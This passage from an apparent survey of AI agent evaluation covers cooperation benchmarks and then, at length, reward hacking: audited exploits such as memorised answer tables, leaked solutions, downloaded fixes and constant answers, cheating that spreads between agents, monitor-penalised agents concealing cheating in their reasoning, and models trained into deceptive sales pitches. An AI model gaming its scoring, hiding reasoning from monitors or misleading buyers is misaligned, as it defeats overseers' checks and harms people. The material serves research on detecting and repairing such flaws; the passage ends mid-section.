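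If a pool shared equally by five players grows by a factor of M, each coin a player contributes returns M/5 coins to that player and M coins to the group. The player's interest therefore conflicts with the group's only when M is between 1 and 5. If the pool grew sixfold, a player would get back 12 coins for every 10 contributed, so even a purely selfish agent would contribute, and high contributions would not be evidence of cooperation.

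The shape of the diagram also helps to explain failures. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) includes a spatial snowdrift game in which an agent does best to clear the snow if nobody else will and to free-ride if somebody else does. This game involves greed but not fear. The paper's stag hunt does involve fear, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. More confidence in each other may help agents in the stag hunt, but it would make free-riding worse in the snowdrift game.

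In a complex environment, "cooperate" is not a single action, so researchers have to choose a policy for cooperators and another for defectors, then measure the payoffs in groups with every mix of the two. For example, cooperators in a coin-collecting game in *Fairness over Equality* (2026) could not pick up coins that didn't match their own colour. The agents were unequal, so the researchers drew separate payoff curves for each type, since an average could have hidden a type with no reason to defect. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) repeated the measurements for two versions of one game because people and simulated agents had played with different settings.

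A Schelling diagram covers only the policies someone chose to plot. It is good evidence of a conflict between two ways of behaving, but it doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable, because a third policy might avoid the dilemma.

### Melting Pot and what training scores hid

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of tests built around unfamiliar partners, at a time when multi-agent researchers still mostly judged agents by their scores in training. Agents may train without limit in a substrate, which is the physical world and its rules. For the test, the researchers add a background population of bots that the agents have never met. A substrate with a background population is called a scenario, and the agents under test are the focal population. Their score is the average reward per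 focal player, excluding the bots' rewards.

Leibo and colleagues explain the design using the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the roads. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar players are present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents may have to adopt the bots' conventions. In universalization mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

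The first version had 21 substrates with two to sixteen players, and about 85 scenarios. To make the bots, the researchers trained agents with special rewards and sometimes chained the learned behaviours together with simple code. One bot in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game that Christoffersen and colleagues also used, cleaned only when others were cleaning. For comparison, the researchers used an agent that acted at random and an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario.

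Each of the three learning algorithms had a selfish version and a prosocial version, which shared rewards among all the players. In the Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to the random agent in the tests. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Training with a shared reward therefore prepares agents poorly for strangers who don't share it. But in Clean Up, only the prosocial versions learned to play much better than random, and the bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents than selfish ones.

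The universalization tests, in which copies of a single agent fill every player slot, exposed a different weakness. In a game about running chemical reactions, one algorithm scored well in training and in other tests but poorly in these. Some of its agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

The reference payoffs turned out to be rough estimates, as the best possible score usually is in a complex environment. Exploiters sometimes scored below the agents under test, either because the bots were too strong to learn against or because the exploiter was selfish in a game that required cooperation.

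*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and let players have different roles. The paper warns that researchers who don't test agents with unfamiliar partners may mistake the agents' adaptation to one another for real progress.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in late 2024 that applied the same method to language-model agents. In five text-based worlds, the agents chose a pub with friends, haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played classic dilemmas on a reality show. A program called the game master determined the outcome of each agent's intended action.

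All entrants had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a stronger one. Teams submitted only the surrounding code, which handled tasks like memory, calculation and prompting the model. They practised on public scenarios for two months. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and co-players.

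Twenty-five teams finished the contest, and the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest opened, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Requiring any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by ten to twenty percentage points. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best entries from the baseline.

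These scores come from one small, old model, so they are weak evidence about current agents. A more lasting finding is that several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the held-out ones, which suggests the teams had tuned their agents to the practice partners.

The contest also measured the ability to find deals that benefit everyone, which is narrower than willingness to cooperate. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent would do well for itself only by finding such deals, so a selfish agent that was good at this would have scored highly.

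### Ranking agents that beat each other in a circle

The organisers ranked entries by Elo, the chess rating system, and then had the top five and the baseline play one another. The entry that had ranked first came last of the six, also by Elo. The winner had ranked fourth by Elo in the earlier stage, second by a voting method called Copeland, and thirteenth by an experimental method that did not average over runs.

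Elo gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A rating system that gives each player a single number, such as Elo, cannot represent a cycle of wins. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90% and C beats A in 90%. If all pairs play equally often, each player wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even chance in every match, although one player actually has a 90% chance of winning.

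Now suppose someone enters three more copies of B. A wins 74% of its games, because most of its opponents are now copies of B, while C wins only 26%. The best-fitting Elo ratings put A about 156 points above B, and B about 156 above C. Elo therefore gives A an 86% chance of beating C, although the agents play exactly as before and A still wins only 10% of those games.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, treat the choice of agent as a game in itself. Each player picks an agent to enter, and the results between agents are the payoffs. The method finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of this game, the kind of outcome that low-regret learners approach. An agent's rating is

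(expected payoff from always entering that agent) − (expected payoff in the equilibrium),

with the other players' choices still following the equilibrium. No rating can be above zero, because nobody gains by deviating from an equilibrium. A game may have many equilibria, so the method looks for one where the largest of these differences is as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the agents that reach it, and repeats the search for the rest.

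In the circle, the equilibrium uses A, B and C a third of the time each. Always entering any one of them does equally well on average, so all three are rated 0. If there are four copies of B, they share B's third and the ratings stay the same. Marris and colleagues prove that copies never change the ratings, for any number of players, even if the players' interests partly coincide. Earlier methods with this property worked only for two players with directly opposed interests.

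The paper's example is a lopsided version of rock, paper, scissors, with a penalty when both players choose the same move. Simple averaging ranks rock first, paper second, the mixed strategy from the Nash equilibrium third and scissors last, even though no opponent can exploit the mixed strategy. With a different population of opponents, averaging can rank any of the three moves first. Deviation ratings give all four strategies the same score.

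Marris and colleagues also rated language models on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a collection of 18 tasks. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, tied for first place because each was especially good at something different.

A tie may be accurate, but it doesn't help a designer who has to choose one agent. If the designer knows how often the agent will meet each partner, an average score weighted by those frequencies is more useful. Deviation ratings are better when the mix of partners is unknown or when people can enter as many copies of an agent as they like.

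The ratings also measure strategic strength, not how much an agent benefits the group. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is rated 0 and cooperating is rated −1, so anyone testing for cooperation has to report welfare as well.

### OpenSocialJax: new rules in every episode

Held-out partners don't help much if a model already knows the game. Guo and colleagues' OpenSocialJax, from October 2026, changes the rules of Clean Up and Commons Harvest and hides them from the agents. In the cleaning game, agents combine two tools to remove waste. Only 7 of the 16 combinations work, and what each one does varies, so there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules. In the harvest game, an apple's value and regrowth rate depend on its colour and ripeness, and this relationship also varies. The rules stay fixed for five trials of up to 400 steps. Agents keep notes between trials but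 can't talk to each other.

The researchers used Schelling diagrams to confirm that both games are dilemmas. The cleaning game has greed but not fear, while the harvest game has both. They then tested eight language models, first in teams of five copies of the same model.

In the cleaning game, agents learned nearly all their tool combinations in the first two trials, and cooperation then declined. Guo and colleagues measured cooperation by the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. Five equal cleaners give 5, while one agent doing 80% of the work and four doing 5% each give about 1.5. The number fell over the trials for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which was probably slow to learn the tools. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

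No team in the harvest game kept its orchard alive to the end of a trial. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games and kept its orchards alive much longer than the other models did. But its orchards lasted longest in the second trial. After that trial, most of its agents concluded that others would take whatever they left.

Another test put five different models together. In the cleaning game, Claude kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. This mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the harvest game, Claude stopped holding back, and the orchard died as early as it did with the weaker models. The games differ in that one agent can clean the river for the whole group but can't stop the other four from eating the apples.

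The benchmark separates learning the rules from sustaining cooperation, two abilities that a single score would mix up. The evidence is still thin, with only three sampled sets of rules for each model and game. The notes contain plausible reasons for the decline, but nobody altered the notes to check whether they caused it.

### Fig: searching for situations that bring out a behaviour

OpenSocialJax varies the rules at random, whereas Fig, a system of language-model agents (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), searches for rules that make a chosen behaviour more likely. A user describes a behaviour such as betrayal, and Fig breaks it into as many as 15 narrower behaviours. It picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones. It then changes the games' rules, the opponents or what the tested model knows, and writes the code to run the games. For betrayal, it might give the tested model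 the last move and program an opponent to trust any promise.

Gu and colleagues used Fig to build 204 working scenarios for six behaviours, and tested five models. The models attempted the target behaviour in an average of 45.2% of episodes, with rates ranging from 79.6% for cooperation to 13.3% for covert coordination.

These rates don't show how often models behave this way in general, because Fig looked for situations that would encourage the behaviour. A comparison with the unmodified game, which was possible for 60 scenarios, is more informative. Fig's changes raised attempts by an average of 10.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 18.1). Of the six behaviours, only exploitation and sabotage clearly increased individually. Cooperation rose by 14.7 points, but the interval included zero. Covert coordination did not rise, perhaps because some scenarios included an instruction not to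 act in secret.

Language models judged most of the behaviour, so the researchers compared the models' verdicts with people's. On the catalogue games, the judge agreed with a human reviewer in 86% of cases, about as often as two reviewers agreed with each other. Reviewers also found that the models playing the games sometimes misunderstood the rules. In one invented game, a model misread the number of players in a berth as a payoff and wrongly concluded that its ally had betrayed it. A judge that saw only the model's later moves could mistake this confusion for strategy.

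### Matrix games or rich worlds

Researchers disagree about how simple a test should be. In a matrix game, they can calculate the equilibrium, the best reply to any partner and the highest possible welfare, so they know exactly how far an agent falls short. They can also change one payoff at a time and run thousands of games with little compute. But a model may have already learned the game, and choosing between two labelled actions may not resemble anything it will do once deployed.

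Rich worlds let agents do things that a matrix game excludes, such as notice that nobody is cleaning the river. But a low score in a rich world is hard to interpret. Before training, one of Mao and Perrault's models chose to fire its cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions in Clean Up but never turned to face the dirt. Its score of zero reflected an inability to navigate rather than an unwillingness to cooperate. A high score can be just as ambiguous, as the idle cook showed, and rich worlds have more scoring flaws for agents to exploit.

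Some designs fall in between. In several Melting Pot substrates, players walk around collecting objects that stand for moves, then receive rewards from a payoff matrix when they meet. Mao and Perrault had their models choose from a list of meaningful actions, such as picking up an onion, and used ordinary code to handle the walking. Fig uses only text games, partly because visual worlds like Melting Pot would cost too much to run with language models.

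Both sides assume that behaviour in one game helps predict behaviour in another, but the evidence for that is weak. Gu and colleagues tested several predictors that estimated, from a description of an unseen game's rules, how likely a model was to attempt the target behaviour. The best had an average squared error of 0.197, compared with 0.214 for a baseline that used the behaviour's frequency in the other games as its estimate. With only 16 games in the test, that difference could easily be due to chance.

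A direct comparison would test twenty or more agents in a matrix game, in a rich world with a matching Schelling diagram, and in a trial of real work with other people's agents. The partners would have to be equally unfamiliar and follow similar strategies in all three tests, since the Concordia rankings changed when only the opponents did. Each agent would also play a version of the rich world where cooperating was in its own interest, and researchers would exclude those that failed, because they lack the skill to cooperate. If the matrix game then predicted behaviour at work as well as the rich world did, designers could use the simpler test and keep its exact benchmarks. If the rich world predicted clearly better among agents that could all play it competently, it would be worth the extra effort and the less exact reference payoffs.

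## How agents exploit flaws in scoring, and how designers repair them

A matrix game needs no separate scoring program, because its payoff table gives the result of every combination of moves. In a richer environment, the designer has to write a program that scores what the agent did. An agent that scores well without doing the intended task is reward hacking. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

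OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. They assumed that an agent with a high score would race well. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

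DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a failure of reward shaping. The targets were meant to guide the boat towards the finish, but they changed which policy was best, as the bonus in the three-cell corridor did. The simulated taxpayers who shifted income between years also followed the rules as written while undermining the planner's objective.

### Goodhart's law in a simple model

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the law with a model in which

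score = true value + error.

Suppose an agent's honest attempts have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scoring program measures those values exactly. One attempt in a thousand finds a flaw in the program and scores 2, although its true value is 0. Training favours high-scoring attempts, and we can model this by keeping the best-scoring attempt out of many.

| Attempts to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
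|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Selection improves the work at first, but as it gets stronger it favours attempts that exploit the flaw. A designer who checked the scoring on ten attempts would probably have missed the flaw. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about proxies in general, which can look sound under weak optimisation and fail abruptly under strong optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage as the drop in true reward from its peak to the end of optimisation. In this example, the true reward falls from 0.90 to 0.01.

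Some errors do less harm than this. Suppose a score is the sum of true value and an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any increase in the winner's score is then an increase in true value. The best of 10 attempts scores about 2.2 and has a true value of 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and has a true value of 2.3. The gap between score and true value doubles, but the selected work still improves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives this result and adds that it cannot fully explain the paper's experiments, in which the true reward eventually fell.

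El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the score and the true value can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. For errors of this kind, they suggest that a score with a 0.99 correlation with the goal is safe for choosing the top 14% of options, but that choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Their main results assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) and still find a case where rare, large errors make over-optimisation harmful. An exploit is an error of this kind because it is rare and raises the score far more than an ordinary scoring mistake.

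A more capable model does not necessarily exploit scoring flaws more, because it is also better at the honest task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. On the hidden tests, stronger models' scores dropped less than weaker models' did, but longer search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores and sometimes widened it. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may come from agents trying and failing to make the features work together.

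*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after pretraining, did so in 0.6%. The two also differ in other ways, but the gap is in the direction the simple model predicts.

### The Avalon-M1 audit

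Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training Avalon-M1-Mini, but they discovered many kinds of flaw only when the agents exploited them. Every one to three days, they checked between ten thousand and a hundred thousand training sessions. They searched for suspicious actions and reconstructed the best three submissions in each environment to see what they did. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which is usually a sign that a constant answer earns points.

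Over the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The table shows how many repositories needed at least one fix of each kind, and some repositories appear in several rows.

| Flaw | Repositories |
|---|---|
| The agent could see reference answers, grading criteria or details of hidden tests | 60 |
| Grading was wrong, or the task was impossible to pass | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
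| The agent could pass off existing software as its own | 15 |
| The agent could recover the solution from files, project history or the network | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| The agent could store the answers to known inputs | 2 |

Most of the leaks came from ordinary conveniences, such as feedback on a failed attempt or an error message that helped the agent try again. Several widely used open environments had similar leaks.

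Agents rarely stored answers, but doing so raised their scores greatly. In one environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The practice programs were public, and a working compiler was available because the agents needed parts of it. One agent ran the practice programs through that compiler and put the results in a lookup table. The environment already tested submissions on altered copies of the programs, but it changed only names and spacing, which the table ignored. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289. Deeper alterations made the table miss 98.6% of the time. According to Zarov and colleagues, the complete fix is to generate new programs for every submission.

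When designers closed one route to a solution, agents often found another. In one set of software tasks, the researchers removed the part of the project's history that contained the solution. A later audit found that agents had downloaded the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues concluded that a repair should enforce the property the designer cares about, such as agents having no access to the solution, instead of blocking one way of violating it.

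Faulty grading can also penalise honest work. If a grader breaks and returns zero, training treats the zero as a real result and discourages whatever the agent did. Some of the new protections caused this problem by blocking legitimate programs.

The audit counts only flaws that somebody found, so we don't know how many remained. The researchers also didn't train a second model on the unrepaired environments, so they couldn't measure how much the repairs changed the finished agent.

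### Scoring that gives guesses nothing

Designers can remove the advantage of giving the same answer every time by changing the scoring formula. In one of the Avalon-M1 environments, agents wrote graphics software that had to accept valid programs and reject faulty ones. In 93% of the visible test cases of this kind, the correct answer was to report failure. The top three submissions each got about 80% of their score from always reporting failure. They scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest submission scored 0.37.

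One remedy that Zarov and colleagues used is Youden's J, a measure that gives both kinds of case equal weight:

J = (share of "fail" cases answered correctly) + (share of "pass" cases answered correctly) − 1.

Suppose that 93 of 100 cases should fail and 7 should pass.

| Strategy | "Fail" cases correct | "Pass" cases correct | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "fail" | 93 of 93 | 0 of 7 | 93% | 0 |
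| Always answer "pass" | 0 of 93 | 7 of 7 | 7% | 0 |
| Toss a coin (average) | 46.5 of 93 | 3.5 of 7 | 50% | 0 |
| Honest but imperfect | 80 of 93 | 6 of 7 | 86% | 0.72 |

Accuracy ranks a program that always answers "fail" above the honest program, but J ranks the honest program higher. J is 0 for any strategy that ignores the case it is judging. If such a strategy answers "fail" with probability p, it gets a share p of the "fail" cases right and a share 1 − p of the "pass" cases, so J is p + (1 − p) − 1 = 0.

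Other corrections may still reward guessing. One environment multiplied the two shares, so a constant answer scored zero but a coin toss scored 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a simulation, a guesser would have scored about 12,200 there, eight times as much as a partial reference solution. Zarov and colleagues therefore recommend running constant, empty and do-nothing strategies through every scoring program and checking that they all score about zero. J does not protect against leaked or stored answers, however, because an agent that has them gets both kinds of case right.

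### How many tasks are exploitable

Estimates of how common such flaws are depend heavily on who looks for them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested three models on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told the models to look for shortcuts that would pass the checks without solving the task, but did not show them the checking code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. A language model flagged the exploits, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 flagged tasks by hand.

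Because of the instruction, the 22% measures the share of tasks that a willing attacker can exploit, not how often a model would cheat when simply asked to do the task. It probably understates the share of flawed tasks, since three models are unlikely to have found every flaw.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows that the rate of exploits found depends heavily on the attacking model. On the same 49 software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches that behaved differently from the correct one in 22.4% of cases, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%. Both models had seen part of the correct patch, labelled as the solution to avoid. Without that excerpt, the newer model's rate fell to 32.0%, and nearly a third of its supposed exploits were actually the correct patch.

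Models cheat much less often when nobody asks them to. Thaman gave 13 models tasks with possible shortcuts and never mentioned cheating. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Zeng and colleagues used different tasks and reported the share of tasks exploited, not the share of runs, so the difference between the two studies' figures doesn't measure the effect of the instruction to cheat.

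Low rates still matter in training, which repeats each task many times and reinforces whatever scores well. Rajan also examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct solution in a case the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, but a language-model reviewer judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports flaws in more than 10% of the environments in the company's production mix, though that figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks as well as exploitable ones.

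### How cheating spreads between agents

All these estimates come from agents working alone. When agents can read each other's work, one agent's exploit becomes an example for the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write special cases for test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Any agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated, while an honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

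Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

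Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In other experiments, an automatic label marked the cheat as rejected, and most agents still copied it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

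Vaid offers two explanations for why cheats spread. One is that agents take an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is allowed, and the other is that they learn the method from any cheat they can see. Identical code spread more when it was labeled accepted in the record, which supports the first explanation. The second explains why rejecting cheats is not enough, since rejected code still shows how to pass the test. Vaid has not yet tested the obvious remedy of deleting rejected cheats from the record.

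Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record had already accepted it. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

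The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%).

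These experiments show that examples and labels cause cheating, because Vaid changed one feature at a time. They probably overstate how often models would cheat in ordinary work, since no honest program could pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models were also not learning from reward. In a training environment like Avalon-M1's, where agents can read each other's transcripts and share one reward, a successful cheat would raise the whole team's score, and training would reinforce cheating in every member.

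### Repair the environment or change the training

Some researchers respond to exploits by continually repairing environments. Thaman found that simple protections, such as removing access to files the agent doesn't need, cut exploits by 87.7% without lowering task success.

Zeng and colleagues automated the process. They first moved the checking program to a separate workspace that the agent could not alter. One model, which could see the checker's code, then attacked it, and another proposed a repair. The system accepted a repair only if a reviewer approved it, known honest solutions still passed and a fresh model could still solve the task. The cycle ran up to 15 times per task. They tested the result on 102 tasks with Claude Opus 5, which is stronger than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that had made the repairs.

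| Claude Opus 5's attempts | Before | After separation | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, checker hidden | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeed, checker visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs cost about $1.45 per task. Repeating them was worthwhile, because after a single validated repair based on attacks collected beforehand, 83.3% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker could read the checker. An agent in training usually cannot read the checker, but it can learn about it from thousands of rewards, so its chances of exploiting the checker may fall somewhere between the last two rows.

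Careless repairs can make scoring reject legitimate work. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct solution. When Zeng and colleagues removed their validation steps, the pass rate for honest attempts fell to 71.2%. Repair also has to keep up with production. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and it froze changes for about a month to rebuild the system. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

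There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that designers can ever fully repair a score. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, from 2022, calls two reward functions unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. If an agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, a pair can be unhackable only when one of the functions is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. Useful unhackable pairs can exist when the set of policies is limited, so the result does not rule out a score that is good enough for the agents a designer will actually train.

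Researchers who expect agents to find new exploits after each repair would instead change the training so that a flawed score does less damage. The obvious change to the objective is to penalize cheating that a monitor detects. Vaid cites research in which agents trained this way kept cheating and learned to write reasoning that concealed it.

Inoculation prompting leaves the reward unchanged. During training, the designer adds an instruction that permits or even requests the exploit, then removes the instruction afterwards. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the model then associates the exploit with the instruction and not with ordinary requests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt, but almost never did so after the instruction was removed.

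Other results are weaker. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude models, but also cites work in which it only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Sentences that resemble the training instruction can bring the bad behaviour back, even if they mean the opposite. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to change what a model learns from cheating by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Cheating in training still led to wider misconduct.

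Repair has the stronger evidence, because it has reduced successful attacks by models that took no part in the repairs. Inoculation also can't replace repair when a designer wants a model to learn the intended skill, because a model that exploits a loophole in nearly every attempt gets almost no practice at the task, however well it behaves later. Changes to training are more useful against flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic does both, and reports evidence that environments designed to teach good conduct substantially reduce reward hacking.

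*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends attacking environments before use, monitoring transcripts during training, and inoculating the model against any reward hacks these checks miss. Anthropic has found that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, so an environment that was safe for one model needs another audit before a stronger model trains in it.

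## When competition rewards deception and harm to outsiders

A company that trains an agent to sell may measure exactly what it wants, which is sales, and the agent may increase them by misleading buyers. The harm to buyers is an externality because the score does not count their losses, so measuring sales more accurately would not prevent it.

### Two sellers who exaggerate

Suppose two sellers compete for 100 buyers and earn 10 on each sale. If both describe their products honestly, or both exaggerate, each gets 50 buyers. If only one exaggerates, it gets 70. Anyone who buys from an exaggerating seller ends up 6 worse off than if the description had been honest. The last two columns show profits if a seller that exaggerates must pay 6 per sale, the same amount each of its buyers loses.

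| Seller A | Seller B | Profits of A and B | Buyers' loss | Profits after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 500, 500 | 0 | 500, 500 |
| Exaggerates | Honest | 700, 300 | 420 | 280, 300 |
| Exaggerates | Exaggerates | 500, 500 | 600 | 200, 200 |

Without the charge, exaggerating earns a seller 200 more whatever its rival does, so both exaggerate. They then earn the same as two honest sellers would, and the buyers lose 600. Giving the sellers a common reward would not help, because their joint profit is 1,000 in every row.

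With the charge, a seller that exaggerates earns 280 instead of 500 against an honest rival, and 200 instead of 300 against an exaggerating one. Honesty is now the dominant strategy, for the same reason that the toll on the narrow road changed the drivers' choices. Any charge above 4 per sale would do this, but a designer who sets the charge equal to the loss doesn't need to know how many customers exaggeration attracts.

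### Training on simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for competitive success produces this kind of harm. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

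The model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. Twenty simulated audience members, played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, commented on the messages and each chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

Success is how often the audience chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's on new items, so 50% means no improvement. Harm is the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged when asked a fixed question about each one, averaged over three runs. The table gives the results for text feedback.

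| Job and model | Trained model's win rate | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

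Populist language in speeches also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

El and Zou's abstract gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. For example, the 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media was a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

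### How far to trust the audience and the detector

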